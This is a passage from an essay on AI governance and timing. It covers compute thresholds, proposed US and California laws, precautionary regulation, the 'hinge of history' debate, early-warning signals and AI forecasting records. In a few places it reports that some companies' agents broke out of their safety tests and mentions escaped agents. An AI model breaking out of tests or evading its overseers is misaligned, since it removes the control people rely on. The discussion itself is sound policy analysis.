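A rule can preserve a mistake. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. Duties tied to a particular frontier model would therefore not cover those models, less than a year after the law took effect, although its duties on the company itself might still apply. Amodei now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. These should stay useful for longer, but developers and regulators would have to measure ability, which evaluators are already struggling to do.

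Rules can also protect the companies that helped write them. To limit this, the first version of the FRONTIER Act set requirements according to a developer's size, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size thresholds protect small firms but don't stop large ones from shaping the tests. A weak early law can also help incumbents. Hashim worried most that Anthropic's draft would use up Congress's willingness to act and prevent a stronger law later.

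The third objection is that a government that can block any model without explaining why can favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. Anthropic was the first developer to lose a released model this way, and Basu calls its chief executive a "MAGA bogeyman". Officials may well have had sound security reasons, but outsiders can't check. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process partly to avoid secret and arbitrary decisions. Published criteria and a right of appeal would be worth having even if current officials have judged every case correctly.

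Supporters of early action often reply that rules can expire or adapt. An expiry date gives legislators a reason to review a rule, but the effect of inaction matters just as much. AI companies benefit from delay when the expiring rule limits them, but have to persuade Congress to renew it when it protects them. For example, a draft House bill in June would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After that, state laws would have applied again unless Congress acted.

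Rules that are easy to adapt can also be easy to revoke. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compared how easily four major frameworks could change. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was among the easiest to change, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act is difficult to amend, though officials can update some provisions and a code of practice without rewriting it. A company deciding whether to trust its rivals' restraint needs a rule that will still exist next year. The duty and the regulator's powers therefore probably belong in a statute, with the regulator free to revise the tests.

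### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and his co-authors, two legal scholars and a mathematician, treat AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and small changes can have large, unexpected effects. Their first principle is that regulators should act early and on a scale that matches the problem. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Waiting for better evidence can therefore make a strong measure less effective.

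The second principle is that rules should change as information arrives. The third is to act on less evidence when a risk could spread quickly. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards after interim tests revealed a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results.

Critics often object that such precaution ignores the benefits people lose. Kolt and colleagues reply that the losses from delay often multiply, while the losses from early action often only add up. Suppose a fault in a widely used agent affects 100 companies. After six months, it affects 6,400 companies if the number doubles every month, but only 700 if the number rises by 100 a month. An extra safeguard that costs the same every month could easily be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

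That is a good argument for treating connected agents more strictly than isolated ones. An agent that orders medicines for one hospital may need only the hospital's own controls, but one that can alter software in a thousand hospitals needs limits before it starts work. The principle is less helpful for new dangers, because a regulator has to know roughly how a harm spreads before deciding how much evidence to demand. Kolt and his co-authors support it mostly with analogies from public health and finance, and leave applying it to particular settings for later work.

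They also say that human checks may be too slow and that automated oversight may become necessary, despite its own risks.

### Which measures could plausibly matter

A measure can change the outcome of a race only if it restrains the most capable developers before they release or copy the dangerous system. Most of the measures in force only help people find out what has happened. For example, a 72-hour deadline for reporting an escaped agent doesn't prevent the escape. Safety plans, incident reports and audits are still worth the small effort they take, because officials need the information to use their other powers well.

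The existing federal power to hold back releases works quickly and could matter, but it is less useful against risks inside a laboratory, where a company may use a model for research long before selling it. Amodei's internal assessments and waiting period, and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in ability, are therefore more promising than another round of tests before release.

California might set rules before Congress does. In December a state senator, Josh Becker, introduced SB 27, which would take effect in April 2027. The bill would place two limits on developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Each developer could use only a certain share of its computing power for that research, and would have to wait before using a new model to automate it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues strongly support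 the bill and have advised one of the organisations behind it. Because most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, the state could bind nearly all of them at once, so none would have to hold back alone. The bill may not pass, though, and an April start leaves the legislature very little time.

Neither California nor Congress can bind developers in China. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, so American companies could slow down by about that much without losing their lead. A few months could be enough to repair hospital software or finish testing a model. A longer slowdown would need an agreement that both countries could verify, and no such agreement is ready to sign.

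None of this would do much to stop people losing control through many small handovers of work, because the organisations that use agents decide what to hand over. The main exception is the EU's rules for high-risk uses, which would require the benefits office to have competent people overseeing its system. But if the office was already using that system when the rules started, it could have until August 2030 to comply, and by then it might have no experienced caseworkers left.

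## How a turning point could be recognised before it has passed

Officials who must act before the evidence is complete need some idea of how likely these years are to be decisive. People have often believed that their own time was decisive. More than 2,200 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the neighbouring states immediately, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes the speech as an example of how easily people overrate the events around them.

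### The hinge of history

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be the most important ever. MacAskill, who later wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* with Moorhouse, made this idea precise enough to assess. He measures a time's influence by how much good people can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then instead of investing it. His hypothesis is that people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that eventually spreads to other stars.

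MacAskill starts from the Self-Sampling Assumption, which says that before looking at any evidence, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If there will be 100 trillion people, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, someone would need evidence about ten million times likelier if they were in that group than if they weren't. A medical trial result that just reaches the usual 5% significance level is about three times likelier if the treatment works than if it doesn't. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more weight than that.

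He also calls the hypothesis "fishy". People whose reasoning places them at the centre of history should suspect a flaw in it, just as someone who deals a deck in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the starting probability in a comment on an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019). Ord argued that early periods should get more of the probability than late ones, because human extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once and would rule out later turning points. He used the mathematician Laplace's rule that something that hasn't happened in $n$ periods has a $1/(n+2)$ chance of happening in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years, which raises the chance to about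 5%, because about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.

MacAskill replied that the same rule would have made the first human 50% sure of being the strongest person who would ever live. The answer also depends on when the count starts. Starting at the Industrial Revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, would give more than 20%. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that rule out later ones. He also objected that MacAskill's method implies that extinction or lock-in in the next century is almost impossible, whatever the evidence.

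Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds the problem in the hypothesis itself. It assumes that humanity survives to settle the stars, but Parfit thought the period decisive largely because humanity might not. If $N$ is the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions, and $N$ is uncertain, the starting probability should be

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) \quad\text{and not}\quad \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}(N)}$$

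where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the possibilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last. That possibility alone contributes $0.1/7{,}700$, or about 1 in 77,000, however many people might live otherwise. For a civilisation spread across the galaxy, MacAskill's figure was one in a million trillion, which is more than ten trillion times smaller.

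The difference is even greater if $N$ counts centuries. With a 10% chance that this century is the last, the chance that it is the most influential one left is at least 10%. So the starting probability depends heavily on how likely an early end seems, which is much of what the two sides were arguing about.

MacAskill also argues that influence grows with knowledge. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and they would have done better to leave their money to later generations, who knew more. Generations after ours will probably know more than we do. Mogensen finds it odd to say that later people have more influence, since earlier people affect everything that later people do. MacAskill avoids this oddity only by counting some of that earlier influence as "investment", which he never clearly defines. Growing knowledge is still a good reason to leave decisions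 to later people if they will still be able to make them.

### A critical juncture needs less

The claim about AI requires only that these years are a critical juncture. There can be thousands of critical junctures, and none has to matter more than every future century. Li Si may even have been right that he was living through one. Qin conquered its rivals by 221 BC, and although the dynasty fell about fifteen years later, its successors kept much of its system of appointed officials. The conquest was therefore important for how China was governed, but not necessarily the most important event in 10,000 ages.

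Nobody has counted critical junctures, so any starting probability for one is partly a guess. Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move it. If $D$ means that the period is decisive and $E$ is the evidence,

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(\text{not }D\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid\text{not }D)}$$

If one such period in 1,000 is decisive, the starting odds are 1 to 999. Evidence that is 100 times more likely to appear in a decisive period than in an ordinary one raises the odds to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

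| Chance before the evidence | Evidence 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord's 5%) | 14% | 34% | 84% |

Evidence strong enough for the right-hand column is rare, because it must almost never appear in ordinary periods. In a 2019 post, MacAskill gets a factor of 100 by supposing that only one of the last 100 centuries seemed decisive to the people living in it. He considers that generous, since the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars would all have seemed decisive at the time. If ten of the hundred centuries did, the factor is only 10, and the 9% falls to 1%. Warnings also add less evidence when they share a source. If a thousand researchers sign a statement after seeing the same test results, their signatures aren't a thousand separate pieces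 of evidence.

MacAskill thinks the best evidence that the present is unusually influential is fast economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce $10^{19}$ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth like today's therefore can't last, and people are more likely to make a critical invention while growth is fast. In 2020 he thought this was stronger evidence that the next few thousand years are unusually influential than that the present generation is. If he and Moorhouse are right that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, the same argument applies to a much shorter period.

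A 9% chance is a poor basis for announcing that the next few years are decisive, but it can justify a precaution. In the earlier example, a rule requiring essential services to keep a tested fallback for their AI agents was worth adopting once the chance of serious harm reached 6%.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems behave differently as they approach a sudden change. A marble in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. If the bowl gets shallower, the marble takes longer to settle, until eventually a small push sends it over the edge. Critical slowing down is this tendency to recover more slowly before a shift. Ecologists look for it in lakes and fisheries, and the usual mathematical sketch is

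$$x_{t+1}=\varphi x_t+\text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the distance from the normal state and $\varphi$ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. If $\varphi$ is 0.5, a shock of 10 units has shrunk to 0.3 after five steps. If $\varphi$ is 0.9, 5.9 units remain. Old shocks then pile up on new ones, and the system swings more widely. When the noise has a variance of 1, the variance of $x$ is

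$$\frac{1}{1-\varphi^2}$$

Raising $\varphi$ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the variance from 1.33 to 5.26. In principle, an observer could detect an approaching turning point from larger fluctuations while the average still looked normal. Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a lake and found such signals more than a year before its food web had finished changing (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011).

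Other causes can produce the same signals. If $\varphi$ stays at 0.5 but the variance of the noise rises to about 3.95, the variance of $x$ is again 5.26, so a society that suffers bigger shocks can look like one that is losing its ability to recover. The correlation between successive values equals $\varphi$, so it would separate the two cases. But estimating it from ten years of quarterly figures gives a standard error of about 0.14 when $\varphi$ is 0.5, so a rise to 0.6 could easily go unnoticed.

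Studying past collapses can also make the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold but sometimes collapsed by chance. The supposed warning signs appeared misleadingly often in the runs that collapsed. Conversely, one very large shock can overturn a stable system that had shown no warning signs.

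Financial markets have some of the best social data, and even there the results are mixed. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that major American and European stock markets did not recover more slowly from small shocks before big crashes, although prices did become more variable. Figures on employment or public trust are sparser, and officials change how they collect them. Even a real signal would show only that the present order was becoming fragile. It wouldn't show that anyone's choices could affect what came next, which a critical juncture requires and a tipping point does not.

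Measuring recovery directly is more promising, because interpreting the result doesn't require a theory of thresholds. The benefits office from the earlier example could switch off its AI system for one day each quarter and record how long staff took to clear the backlog. If that took two days in the first year and nine in the third, with a similar number of claims, the office would be losing its ability to go back to working without AI.

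### Forecasters who were too slow

Most people use expert opinion as their evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in October. The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events) had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

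| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that agents complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
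| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

The median forecast for mathematics, from more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, was wrong by about 28 years on a question in their own field. Todd had given that result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. It is therefore weak reassurance that most experts expect some ability to be decades away. The last row matters just as much, because forecasters were right that the economy would hardly change. They underestimated the speed of invention but not the speed of its effects, a distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor also make.

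The forecasting misses are also less independent than they look. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd admits he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Other forecasters may have made the same mistake on many questions at once. The next error may not be in the same direction, especially if everyone now extrapolates the faster trend.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

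Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. In June 2026, Amodei estimated that powerful AI was probably one or two years away. If the same ratio applied, it would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2032. A rule based on short-term predictions may well fail for longer ones, but the range is a reasonable correction to an estimate from someone who sells AI.

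Surveys of longer-term expectations are less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved thirteen years closer in one year, to 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared a panel's views in spring 2026 with those it had given about nine months earlier, and found that expectations were still moving upward.

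Decisiveness depends on how much a choice would change the outcome, and none of these forecasts addresses that. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the outlook would change under a different policy. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters at ordinary questions, but listed conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

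Conditional questions are hard for both people and machines. A forecaster might say that a catastrophe is 5% likely if Congress passes a certain AI law and 4% likely if it doesn't. The law might still be helpful, because Congress is more likely to pass it after alarming news, when a catastrophe is already more likely. Nobody can score both halves of the forecast, because Congress will either pass the law or not.

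### Five tests for a break with the past

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* proposes five practical tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies. On the evidence of 2026, the results differ from test to test.

- *Forecastability.* If simple scaling trends keep predicting how well models perform, AI remains an ordinary technology. The faster trend since 2024 has held, although it surprised most experts. This test could miss something important, because AI could improve exactly on schedule until it was able to overpower a government.
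- *Self-improvement.* Systems that materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight would indicate a break. Agents now do much of the work at leading AI companies, but people still set the priorities. The condition about oversight makes the test very strict, since research could speed up tenfold under supervision and still not count.
- *Governance.* The question is whether audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm, or whether harm grows faster than oversight. The break-ins during safety tests are a bad sign, though companies did disclose and investigate them.
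- *Resources.* AI stays bounded while computing power, energy and data are scarce. They still are, but developers need less computing power each year to reach a given ability.
- *Absorption.* Continuity means that labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and a break means that events overwhelm them within months. So far most employers have had time. But legislators who have passed nothing might be adapting calmly or might already be overwhelmed, and the test doesn't distinguish these.

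The tests are a sensible list of things to watch, and two of them, self-improvement and governance, bear on the worst outcomes. But they set no numerical thresholds, so a gradualist and an alarmed observer could both feel confirmed by the same year's news. Sarma and colleagues suggest more definite triggers for no longer assuming that there is plenty of time, including AI that can complete several-week software projects by itself and the automation of more than half of AI research. People would still argue about how to measure half of AI research, but less than they would about what "materially" means.

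All five tests also measure departures from trend, not whether people can still choose between outcomes or reverse them. AI could therefore depart from trend on every test without these years being a critical juncture, or stay on trend while thousands of organisations quietly gave up the ability to work without it.

### When the answers come too late

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks it is a mistake to wait for clear signs. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) explains that the 50% is a rough figure that reflects several unresolved basic disagreements about AI. He doesn't expect anyone to resolve them before it is too late to change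 course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

Some answers will probably come late. Researchers can check today's models largely because people can still judge most of the models' work. Once systems are much more capable than people, their developers may have to rely on other AI systems to judge that work. They might learn whether an alignment method still works under those conditions only by relying on it.

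Scientists are slow to agree even when the evidence is available. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. *Science and speculation* (Cotra 2026) points out that something like a consensus took about eighty more years. Cotra defends the strict standards behind this delay because they let people with very different starting assumptions eventually agree. But a government that waited for the same standard of proof about AI could wait far longer than Irving's ten years.

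Arrhenius is a favourable example because he turned out to be right. MacAskill's 2019 post lists trains, bicycles and horse manure among the things whose dangers people once exaggerated. Irving's argument would apply to any feared technology whose worst effects come without warning. The argument is a reason not to be very reassured by a lack of proof, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. Someone who thought the chance was 1% before reading the essay would have a stronger reason to act early, but no reason to raise that estimate.

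People have also learned the answers to some important questions early enough to use them. Before 2026, for example, they could only guess whether leading companies' agents would break out of their tests, and we now know that some did.

### What should count against each view

Higher AI test scores no longer help much in deciding between the three main views, since all three allow for AI that keeps improving. Observations that a view's supporters don't expect would be more useful. Supporters should list these observations in advance, with dates, because it is easy to explain almost anything afterwards.

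People who think the next few years are decisive expect that, in the words of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, "we simply won't have time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error". They should become less confident if AI does most of the research at leading companies for two years and progress doesn't speed up, since that would suggest that experiments or computing power are the limit. They should also become less confident if a reversal succeeds, for example if a government withdraws a widely used agent after an accident and services recover within a few months. If countries with very different AI rules were in much the same position by the mid-2030s, the choices they made this decade would look less important. If powerful AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2032, Amodei's forecast would have failed even on a lenient reading.

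People who expect gradual, correctable change should worry if the delay between a new ability and its routine use shrinks from years to months in fields such as medicine and law, where they expect resistance. Recursive self-improvement would also be cause for worry, as Narayanan has already accepted. Serious attacks on hospitals and power companies would damage the safety argument if the victims had the same AI tools as their attackers and several months' warning. It would also be damaged if officials agreed that some use of AI was harmful, tried to end it, and found that they couldn't.

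Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of the three to refute because its supporters expect little visible change at first. National statistics probably wouldn't reveal the early losses, but tests inside organisations might. If agencies that handed decisions to AI five years ago can still do the work by hand during drills, and their staff still catch most of the errors planted in the AI's drafts, skills are lasting better than the theory implies. It would also weaken the theory if governments that collect a shrinking share of their revenue from wages kept responding to voters as before. Evidence that a few owners keep firm control of their AI systems would also count against the claim that humans in general are losing control.
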